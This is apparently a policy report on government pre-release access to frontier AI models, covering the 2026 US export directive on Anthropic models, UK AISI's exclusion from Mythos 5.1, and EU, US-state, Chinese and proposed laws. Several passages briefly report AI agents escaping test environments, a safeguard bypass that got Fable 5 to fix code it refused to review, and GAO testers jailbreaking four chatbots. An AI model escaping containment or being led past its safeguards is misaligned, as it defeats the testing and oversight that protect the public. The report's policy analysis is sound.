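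Dropping a promise doesn't excuse any earlier failure to keep it. OpenAI's 2023 promise of government access applied to each release until the company replaced the framework in April 2025. Anthropic dropped its promise to notify the US government, but only after notice for Claude Opus 4 was already due. Only Anthropic or the government could confirm that the notice arrived.

The pledges to pause are different because developers mostly changed them before the conditions for a pause arose. This arguably breaks no promise. Developers had little experience when they wrote the first frameworks, and they said openly that they would revise them. A company that could never correct a bad rule would write only very cautious ones. If the condition never arose, no government missed a test or warning it was due.

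Governments act on developers' promises long before developers have to keep them. When Donelan was asked whether the government would introduce an AI bill that session, she said no and cited the "landmark agreement" on testing as part of what Britain was doing instead. If a company withdraws from such an agreement a year later, it breaks no rule, but the government has lost a year in which it could have legislated.

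A promise that a developer withdraws before it falls due is neither kept nor broken. For later models the finding is "no promise", but the withdrawal is still worth recording, because a government deciding whether to rely on a developer's next promise needs to know what happened to the last one. Timing matters too, because a developer that drops a threshold years before any model could reach it has probably changed its mind about the risk, while one that drops it as a model gets close may be avoiding the obligation. Developers could remove doubt about their motives by applying each revision only to models they have not yet begun to train, which would leave the old promise in force for the model a government is waiting to test.

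## What happens when one government restricts another's access?

A developer that is willing to share a model with a foreign testing body may still withhold it because its own government asks it to. This seems to have happened in September 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 without giving it to UK AISI. Three months earlier, the US government had forced Anthropic to withdraw two models it had already released.

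### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 in the second week of June 2026. Mondaq's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access To Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* explains that Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model. Fable 5 has safeguards for general use. Anthropic lifted some of them for Mythos 5, which it gave to far fewer customers. A minister told the House of Lords on 16 June that UK AISI had access to both before release (Westminster Brief's transcript).

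At 5.21 pm Washington time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an export control directive, an order restricting the supply of technology to foreigners. The directive required the company to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for "any foreign national", inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. *Anthropic disables Fable 5, Mythos 5 after US directive* (Aydoğan Ağlarcı, 2026) reports Anthropic's account of the order. Anthropic switched off both models for everyone rather than try to sort its users by nationality. Sorting them would have been hard, because many people use a model through other companies' software.

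Anthropic said the letter did not explain the security concern in detail. The company understood that someone had found a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards by asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. It called the problem minor and said other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same. It also said it had spent thousands of hours before the release testing the safeguards with the US government, UK AISI and others. Anthropic disagreed with the order but obeyed it.

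Many security specialists disagreed with it too. iTnews' *Security leaders say lift export controls for Anthropic's Mythos-class models* reported that 42 of them had signed an open letter arguing that the controls took good tools away from defenders and did little to hinder attackers. One signatory, Katie Moussouris, had read the research paper behind the order and wrote that Fable 5 refused to review code for security problems but agreed to fix it. She said that removing the ability to fix such code would make the model worse at repairing software. Anthropic had asked for her assessment, and the government has not published its own, so the public has heard mostly one side of the technical argument.

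The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on 30 June after a review, according to *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026). The suspension had lasted 18 days. UK AISI must have regained access by late July, when it was running Mythos 5 in its own tests.

Mondaq calls the directive the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model. It overrode both Anthropic's release and its arrangements with foreign testers, even though UK AISI had already helped test the model. Anthropic mentions no exception for allied governments in its account.

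The administration has also relied on requests. In June it asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6. Sam Altman told staff that this was "not our preferred long term model", according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), but OpenAI restricted GPT-5.6 to partners the government had vetted. In July a White House official still said that decisions on the timing and scope of releases "rest entirely with the companies", according to Quartz (2026).

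### September and October 2026, by date

Most of these events are on the record. The main exceptions are the White House's request to OpenAI and Anthropic, which Politico reported, and its withdrawal, which The Telegraph reported.

| Date | What happened | Who says so |
|---|---|---|
| 1 September | Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to selected US organisations, and UK AISI did not get it | Anthropic; UK AISI's director |
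| 3 September | OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which UK AISI had already tested | UK Cabinet Office |
| 22 September | Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | The companies |
| 24 September | Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies to keep new models from UK AISI until US agencies had tested them | Two unnamed people, one of them a senior US official; an unnamed British official the next day |
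| 11 October | The Telegraph reported that the White House had reversed this | The Telegraph |
| 12 October | The British AI minister said UK AISI was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon | The minister, in a speech |
| 1 December | UK AISI published results for GPT-6.2 Astra, which it had tested before launch | UK AISI; OpenAI |

UK AISI did not have access to Mythos 5.1 when Anthropic announced it. Stan (2026) reports in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* that Anthropic described the model as "only available to a set of U.S. organizations" and said it was working with the US government to extend access in the US and abroad. De Zoete, UK AISI's director, confirmed the exclusion in a letter that month to Liam Byrne, chair of the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee. The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us* quotes de Zoete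 as writing that Anthropic had made clear at the time that no organisation outside the US had the model. Byrne (2026) had complained on 7 September, in *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, that the institute had taken almost two months to respond to the committee's request to meet.

His letter does not settle why Anthropic kept the model from British testers. Ticong pointed out in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* that Anthropic had also restricted Mythos 5 to selected American organisations, yet had let UK AISI test it. A restriction on customers therefore need not have excluded British testers. Some British officials suspected that Washington had asked Anthropic to withhold the model but had no confirmation, according to Minval Politika, an Azerbaijani site that relayed the Financial Times' report. Andy Burnham, the prime minister, did not explain the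 exclusion when Sir Ed Davey, the Liberal Democrat leader, raised the report in Parliament on 9 September. He replied that AI posed risks to national security but could also help to keep the country safe, according to LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’*.

Politico's report two weeks later supported the officials' suspicion and traced the request to the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director. The senior official defended the request "because they're American companies" and called it "our policy with every new frontier model". An official who defends a request is unlikely to have made it up, and a British official separately confirmed the report to Bloomberg, so the request very probably existed. Politico also reported that Anthropic appeared to have complied so far. But neither government has published the request, and the accounts don't date it, so it's unclear whether Washington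 made it before 1 September.

It's also unclear which models the request affected. Kelly understood it to cover the models released on 22 September, but UK AISI does not appear to have disclosed whether it tested any of them beforehand.

### The reversal and what followed

Early evidence for the reversal was thin. Reuters' story, carried by The Straits Times, relied on The Telegraph's report, and representatives of Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately comment. The next day Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, said in a speech at Imperial College London that Britain had been working with the US government and the developers "to retain access" to the most powerful models before release. He credited talks at the UN in New York and at a gathering of AI developers hosted by King Charles at Dumfries House in Scotland.

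By saying "retain", Narayan avoided conceding that Britain had lost any access. The Indian Express noted that ministers had never confirmed a loss of access beyond Mythos 5.1. His example, Gemini 4 Argon, is weak evidence that the request had ended, because it is a Google model and Politico's report named only OpenAI and Anthropic.

The test of GPT-6.2 Astra in November is much better evidence, because it involved one of the two companies and took place before launch. Neither Anthropic nor UK AISI, however, appears to have announced that the institute has since received Mythos 5.1 or tested a newer Anthropic model before release.

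Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that access was restored after 17 days, but that is the time between Politico's report and The Telegraph's, so the actual gap may have been longer. By 11 October, American organisations had been using Mythos 5.1 for 40 days.

No further American restriction on British testing seems to have become public by early December. Britain announced an extra £120 million for the institute on 24 October, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give a new British biosecurity laboratory credits to use their models. This suggests that both companies still want good relations with the British government, though credits for released models do not replace testing of unreleased ones.

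On 30 November, Burnham told a parliamentary committee that he wanted the G20 group of large economies to agree a compact on AI during Britain's 2027 presidency. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* lists independent verification of AI development among his principles. An international agreement could give foreign testers a claim to access that doesn't depend on each company's goodwill. But the United States would have to accept it, and the leaders' summit isn't until November 2027.

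### Security precaution or American control?

The American position has a reasonable basis. A model that finds weaknesses in software will find them in American government systems too, and the senior official told Politico that the aim was to secure US systems before partners received the models. Sharing an unreleased model also creates another place where something could go wrong. A cautious official could have cited UK AISI's July incident, though no published account gives it as a reason for the request.

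Reviewing a model first also does not have to mean that the US government prevents Britain from testing it. OpenAI submitted Astra for American review, and UK AISI still tested it before release. If the US government finishes its checks early enough, UK AISI can then run its own without delaying the launch.

The restriction on Mythos 5.1 is harder to explain this way. Anthropic gave the model to American organisations on 1 September, so either the US government had finished its review or it was willing to let private companies have the model before an allied government's testers did. Securing American systems could take longer than testing the model, which might justify some further delay, but a restriction that lasts until those systems are secure has no obvious end date. The US testing scheme may contain a rule about foreign testers, but the scheme is unpublished, so outsiders can't check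 whether officials followed one.

Keeping UK AISI out also hurts the United States. Four days after Politico's report, the institute published its finding on Astra's simulated supply-chain attacks, which American officials had as much reason as British ones to want. CAISI has a far smaller budget and might not have found the same thing.

The episode made British officials fear that Washington would become the only reviewer of frontier models, according to Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026). Before the exclusion became public, the Cabinet Office had already ordered an urgent assessment of the risk of losing access, Minval Politika reported. Asked how long the restored access would last, Narayan told Bloomberg, in an interview carried by NDTV Profit, that a country using someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence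 of any outcome". But he was very confident that UK AISI would be able to test the latest models.

The speed of the reversal partly supports his confidence. Britain persuaded Washington to give way within weeks, perhaps partly by arguing that its tests were useful. But Washington did so at its own discretion, and no published agreement prevents it from making the same request for the next model. UK AISI's arrangements are with companies, so Britain has no such promise from the US government.

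The US government may well have acted for security reasons, but British access would still depend on its permission. The public evidence can't establish the motive, but the evidence of US control is fairly strong. The US government cut off foreign users by legal order in June and apparently kept British testers out by request in September. British legislation might oblige Anthropic to provide a model, but it could not cancel an American export control. A company facing these conflicting demands could keep the model out of Britain altogether.

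### What the developers could have done

No published order stopped Anthropic from sharing Mythos 5.1 with UK AISI. According to Bloomberg's report in NDTV Profit, the request was not a legal directive, and Anthropic gave the institute no explanation. OpenAI had given UK AISI its most powerful model just before Anthropic's release. These facts support a charge that Anthropic gave up British testing too easily.

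There is also considerable evidence against that charge. IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* reported that Anthropic had never previously excluded UK AISI from its pre-release evaluations. The company disclosed the restriction when it released the model, and in the same month promised "wide-ranging access" to another outside institute. A developer trying to escape scrutiny would be unlikely to do either. Anthropic also had reason to fear the consequences of refusing, since the June directive had left it without its two newest models for 18 days and it was preparing to sell shares to the public.

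How to judge Anthropic depends mostly on when the US government made its request. If it asked before 1 September, Anthropic gave way to pressure from its home government. If it asked later, Anthropic made the original decision itself, for reasons that remain unknown. In either case, Anthropic could have explained the decision to UK AISI, unless officials had asked it not to.

OpenAI's conduct looks better, but the evidence comes only from before and after the dispute. UK AISI tested Astra before Politico reported the request and GPT-6.2 Astra after the reported reversal. There is no public record of whether OpenAI offered the institute early access to GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which came out in between, so outsiders can't tell whether it complied with the request.

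## Where does the law require access?

No law in the EU, California, New York or Illinois requires developers to let a government test every new model before release. The European Commission can demand access to a model and fine a company that refuses, but it may not be able to do so before the model goes on the European market. The American state laws mainly require developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. China requires checks before a public launch, mostly for political and other unwanted content.

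The table separates three duties: publishing a framework, following it, and letting someone outside the company test the model.

| Law or code | Publish a framework | Follow it | Let outsiders test the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | No | No | Yes, if the Commission requests access |
| EU Code of Practice (voluntary) | A summary, where needed to reduce risk | Yes | Yes, with two exemptions; the testers need not be officials |
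| California, SB 53 (in force) | Yes | Yes | No, but developers must disclose whether they used outsiders |
| New York, RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | Yes | Yes | No, but developers must disclose whether they used outsiders |
| Illinois, SB 315 (audits from 2028) | Yes | Yes | Compulsory outside audits, which may not involve running the model |
| China, generative AI measures (in force) | No | No | Yes, before a public launch |

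### What the European Commission can demand

The AI Act's heaviest duties for general-purpose AI apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm. A model normally qualifies if its training took at least 10^25 arithmetic operations, and the AI Office can add models trained with fewer, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI laws by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. The developer must evaluate such a model but may use its own staff to do so.

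Officials can reach the model through separate powers, which the Commission has had since 2 August 2026. The European Commission's consolidated text of the Act sets them out:

- Under *Article 91*, the Commission can request a developer's documents and any other information it needs to check compliance.
- Under *Article 92*, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself if that information is insufficient, or if it is investigating a systemic risk. The Commission can request access through an API or by other means, including the source code.
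- Under *Article 93*, the Commission can request safeguards if an evaluation raises serious concern. It can also request that the developer restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
- Under *Article 101*, it can fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Refusing access to a model is one of the grounds.

The Commission's requests for access are backed by fines. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million for refusing to let the Commission test its model.

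In July 2026 the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) set out what access can include. The Commission may ask for the model's weights, the computers it runs on, and every level of access the developer's own employees have, which is usually much more than testers get under voluntary arrangements. The Commission must set a deadline, and it can make the developer switch off any logging that would record what the testers do.

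The Commission can appoint independent experts to do the testing. In judging their independence, it must consider any contracts they have had with any developer over at least the previous 12 months. Many of the people who know most about testing frontier models learned by working with developers, so the Commission may have to choose between experience and independence. The rule doesn't bar such experts, but a developer can object to an appointment.

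### Does any of this apply before release?

The Act covers models that a developer places on the EU market. *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, published by the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP), notes that the Act excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market. On a plain reading, the AI Office could not use Article 92 to demand access to a model that its developer is still testing.

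At least one duty starts earlier. Developers must notify the Commission when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. Officials then know the model is coming but can't run it.

Internal deployment might also bring a model under the Act. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) says that a model counts as placed on the market if its developer builds it into an AI system and puts that system into service. The exemption for purely internal uses does not apply to models with systemic risk. The Act could therefore cover a frontier model that a company's staff use every day, even before any customer sees it. The argument is weaker if those staff all work in California, because the Act defines putting a system into service in terms of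 use in the Union.

The July regulation also lets the Commission order interim measures in urgent cases, including keeping a model off the market, if it finds on first examination that the developer has broken the Act. This suggests that the Commission expects to act before some releases. But it would need evidence of a breach, and a model can be dangerous even if its developer has broken no rule.

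Suppose a developer learns in March that a model in training will pass the threshold, starts using it in-house in May, and releases it in Europe in July. The developer must notify the Commission in March. The Commission could argue from May that the Act applies, though the developer might well dispute this. The Commission's power to demand access is clear only from July.

A developer can also keep a model out of Europe. Anthropic, for example, first offered Mythos 5.1 only to American organisations. Article 92 would probably not apply to a model with no European users, however dangerous it was.

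After AI agents escaped during tests in summer 2026, Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic* reported that specialists doubt whether the Act applies to incidents in tests before a model's launch. A Commission official told Euronews, however, that the Act could apply if a model broke out of its test environment and affected the EU market. That would let regulators ask questions after an escape, but it wouldn't entitle them to test every unreleased model as a precaution.

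### The Code of Practice

The EU also has a voluntary Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the Act. Its safety and security chapter requires signatories to have qualified independent evaluators assess their models for systemic risk, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025). Signatories must also give the evaluators adequate access, which can include the model's chain of thought and the version with the fewest safeguards.

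A developer can skip the outside evaluation if its model is comparable to one already shown to be safe, or if the developer has made reasonable efforts to find evaluators and failed. The first exemption avoids needless repetition, but it could be lenient on a company that releases many models in small steps. Each model may be similar to the one before it, even if the newest is very different from the one that outsiders tested.

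None of the evaluators has to work for a government, though an early draft did give officials a role. It called for independent testing before deployment "such as by the AI Office and appropriate third-party evaluators", according to The Decoder's *EU AI Office proposes external testing for large scale models*. CSIS recounts that industry said even the narrower final version went beyond the Act, while Yoshua Bengio, who helped lead the drafting, insisted that companies should not grade their own work.

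The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Mistral and Cohere among the signatories. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which is the one that matters for testing. It has therefore accepted a duty to use outside evaluators that its own June 2026 framework doesn't mention.

Meta refused to sign the Code, saying that it restricts innovation and that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI" (Euronews, 2025). NVIDIA, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud are not on the list of signatories either. Companies that don't sign must still comply with the Act. *Article 55* requires developers of models with systemic risk to show the Commission "alternative adequate means of compliance" if they follow neither an approved code nor a European standard. The Commission can also demand access to Meta's models on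 the same terms as any other developer's. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) notes that publishing a model's weights does not exempt its developer from the systemic-risk duties.

Mistral signed the Code, which requires a framework, yet in June 2026 the Future of Life Institute was still urging the company to publish a full one. Mistral may have given the AI Office an unpublished framework, since signatories need to publish only a summary, and only where it helps reduce systemic risk. Or the chapter may not have applied to any of Mistral's models.

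### What the Commission has done so far

Before August 2026, European officials could not enforce the EU's AI law, so their access to models depended on good relationships with developers. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI* reported in May that OpenAI had offered the Commission access to GPT-5.5 Cyber, while four or five meetings with Anthropic about Mythos had produced no access. UK AISI had already tested Mythos without any legal power to require access.

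In late August, within a month of getting its new powers, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information, in two sets, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. In one set, it asked developers about security, independent evaluations, and how they monitor models after release. It sent the other to more than 30 companies that had not published adequate summaries of their training data. Arab48 reported in October that Chinese companies had also received requests, but they may have received only the questions about training data.

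The Commission is also building secure facilities to test advanced models itself and is in close contact with OpenAI and Anthropic about them, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). A right to employee-level access would be hard to use without such facilities.

On 6 November the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic more questions, this time about agents that had escaped from test environments. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said the companies had reported incidents, but the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) quotes her as saying that requests for information always come first and that investigations can follow. She did not include a demand for access to a model among these steps, and the Commission does not appear to have announced one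 since.

Virkkunen also said that the Act obliges developers of very capable models to have external experts test them. Her statement is stronger than the Act's text. In CSIS's reading, the Act treats outside evaluation as a valuable option, and the obligation comes from the Code. The difference matters most for Meta, which could argue that thorough testing by its own staff is enough.

### California, New York and Illinois

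California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act cover companies with annual revenue of at least $500 million whose models took more than 10^26 operations to train. This compute threshold is ten times the EU's. Both laws require these companies to publish a framework and follow it, but neither requires outside evaluation.

In July 2025, California lawmakers amended their bill to require developers to hire a third-party evaluator, but they removed the requirement before the final vote. The first version of New York's RAISE Act had a similar requirement, which lawmakers dropped after fierce opposition from industry. Both laws now only require developers to disclose whether they used outside evaluators. That is still useful, because developers covered by the laws can't leave the subject out, as Google did when it released Gemini 2.5 Pro.

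SB 53 also gives California some information about unreleased models, but not access to them. Large developers must regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. Meta promises to send authorities very similar summaries about the models its staff use, so in California its promise may add little to what the law already requires.

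Illinois went further with SB 315, which requires outside audits from 2028. The law will strengthen the duty to follow a framework, but it won't necessarily give anyone access to a model before release, because an auditor can check whether a company complied without running the model. CSIS nonetheless discusses these audits together with third-party evaluations of models.

The state laws may not last. In December 2025 President Trump ordered a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and in March 2026 the White House asked Congress to override them with a single national framework.

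### How a promise becomes enforceable

A law that requires developers to follow their own frameworks can make a voluntary promise legally binding. Suppose a developer's framework promises UK AISI four weeks with a model, but the developer gives it only one week. Under SB 53, California's attorney general could seek a fine, even though the promise was to a British body with no powers of its own. The state would not have to decide how much testing is enough, because the company had already set the standard.

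None of the frameworks compared earlier promises to give a government access, so there is currently no such promise to enforce. The mechanism also gives developers a reason to word their promises cautiously. If a developer writes that it will involve government testers "where appropriate", the attorney general has to prove that leaving them out was inappropriate.

Developers can also choose which document the law applies to. Anthropic has a separate compliance framework, and OpenAI has its Frontier Governance Framework. A promise made only in another policy or a blog post may fall outside the duty to comply. SB 53 doesn't stop a developer from weakening its framework, but a developer that materially changes the framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

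An allegation against OpenAI shows how much the wording of a framework can matter. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, claimed that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, which the company was treating as High for cyberattacks. According to Fortune, the group argued that OpenAI's framework required safeguards against such a model acting contrary to its users' intentions, and that OpenAI had released it without them. OpenAI said the wording was ambiguous, it meant those safeguards for models that could also work alone for long periods, and it was confident it had complied with the law.

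It isn't clear whether the attorney general took up the complaint, so the case doesn't settle what counts as a violation. OpenAI's defence is still awkward, because the company wrote the ambiguous passage. If courts accept a developer's own reading whenever its text is unclear, developers have a reason to write unclearly. Courts could prevent this by interpreting ambiguous promises against the company that drafted them, as they often do with contracts.

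### China's registration rules

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services have applied since August 2023. If a service could influence public opinion, the provider must assess its security and register it with the authorities before offering it to the public. The Financial Times reported in 2024 that officials also tested the models with batches of questions. This is compulsory government testing before launch, which neither the EU nor any American state requires.

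The tests mostly concern content. A 2024 technical standard lists 31 risks, including threats to "core socialist values", discrimination, and breaches of commercial or personal rights. Providers must prepare at least 2,000 test questions. The model must refuse at least 95% of a set of questions it should not answer, and no more than 5% of a set it should answer.

A model could meet these standards and still be very good at finding weaknesses in software, because the tests measure what it refuses to say, not the limits of its abilities. The rules also apply only to services for the public in China, so a company can use a model internally without registering it. The Chinese government gets early access through registration, but probably learns little about the dangers that Western safety frameworks concentrate on.

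### Proposals in Washington

Several American proposals would make testing before release compulsory. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would require developers to take part in a Department of Energy testing programme before deploying an advanced model. The House bill of November 2026 would put the NSA in charge of compulsory reviews. Both bills will lapse when a new Congress begins in early January 2027 unless they pass first.

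The most detailed public argument is about a blueprint for a federal law that OpenAI published in June 2026. Under the proposal, once CAISI had enough staff and equipment, the most capable models would have to undergo its evaluation before public release. CAISI could recommend safeguards but could not block a release, and the developer would have to publish the findings and its response to them. If CAISI missed a deadline set in the law, the developer could release the model without penalty.

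In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a critique for the Institute for Security and Technology, Khan (2026) argues that an evaluator that cannot withhold permission is not really a gate. She considers publicity and legal liability workable sanctions for most harms but not for catastrophes, because a lawsuit cannot undo a biological attack.

Khan is most critical of the deadline, because it could let models go on sale untested when CAISI has too many to evaluate. If the law gave CAISI 30 days and two companies submitted models in the same week, CAISI might finish only one evaluation, and the other model could go on sale on day 31. Khan suggests either funding CAISI to match its workload or replacing automatic permission at the deadline with a limited extension. A draft House bill, the Great American AI Act, implies funding of about $100 million a year, roughly ten times what CAISI has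 now. Khan thinks the main constraint would be hiring experts, because AI companies can pay them more.

She also warns that Congress could cancel SB 53 before the federal regime is ready to replace it, leaving a period when neither works. OpenAI wants the federal law to override state laws on the same risks, but CAISI does not yet have agreed methods for measuring some of them, such as a model escaping human control.

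OpenAI's blueprint partly answers these objections. It argues for several sources of expertise instead of "a single institutional gatekeeper", and for adding to CAISI's duties only as its capacity grows. Khan accepts that preventing a single government censor from blocking a release is a legitimate aim. Even without a veto, developers could no longer decline to be tested under the plan, and the public would see the kind of results that CAISI has recently stopped publishing.

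Anthropic published a competing proposal eight days after OpenAI's. It would model testing on aviation safety and let the government block or reverse a deployment that failed the tests. The choice between the two proposals depends partly on how reliable the tests are. Short tests can miss dangerous abilities, so a government with the final say might officially approve a harmful model. But when the agency is slow or unsure, OpenAI's plan would expose the public to an untested model, whereas a strict veto would make the developer wait.

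Legislation may get more attention in the new Congress. Senator Maggie Hassan, who is due to chair the Senate's homeland security committee, plans an early hearing on AI risks and has called on Congress to act quickly. She was responding to covert tests by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress. MeriTalk (2026) reports that GAO investigators got past the safeguards of Claude, Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT in less than 12 hours of testing on each, and obtained information that could help someone carry out an attack. The investigators didn't need the developers' consent because anyone can use the four services, but they would have needed it to test a model before release.

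### Proposals in London

Britain has no law requiring developers to give the government access to models before release. Labour's 2024 manifesto promised "binding regulation" for the few companies developing the most powerful models, but UK AISI still has no power to demand access. Turning its current access into a legal right would mean settling questions that now depend on trust, such as which models are covered, how many weeks testers get, and whether a company must wait for the results before releasing a model.

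A right to test models only once they are on sale in Britain would have the same weakness as the EU's, because a developer could launch elsewhere first. A law could instead require developers to give early access if they want to sell the model in Britain later. That would give them a commercial reason to cooperate, but new models might reach British customers later, and some companies might decide not to sell in Britain.
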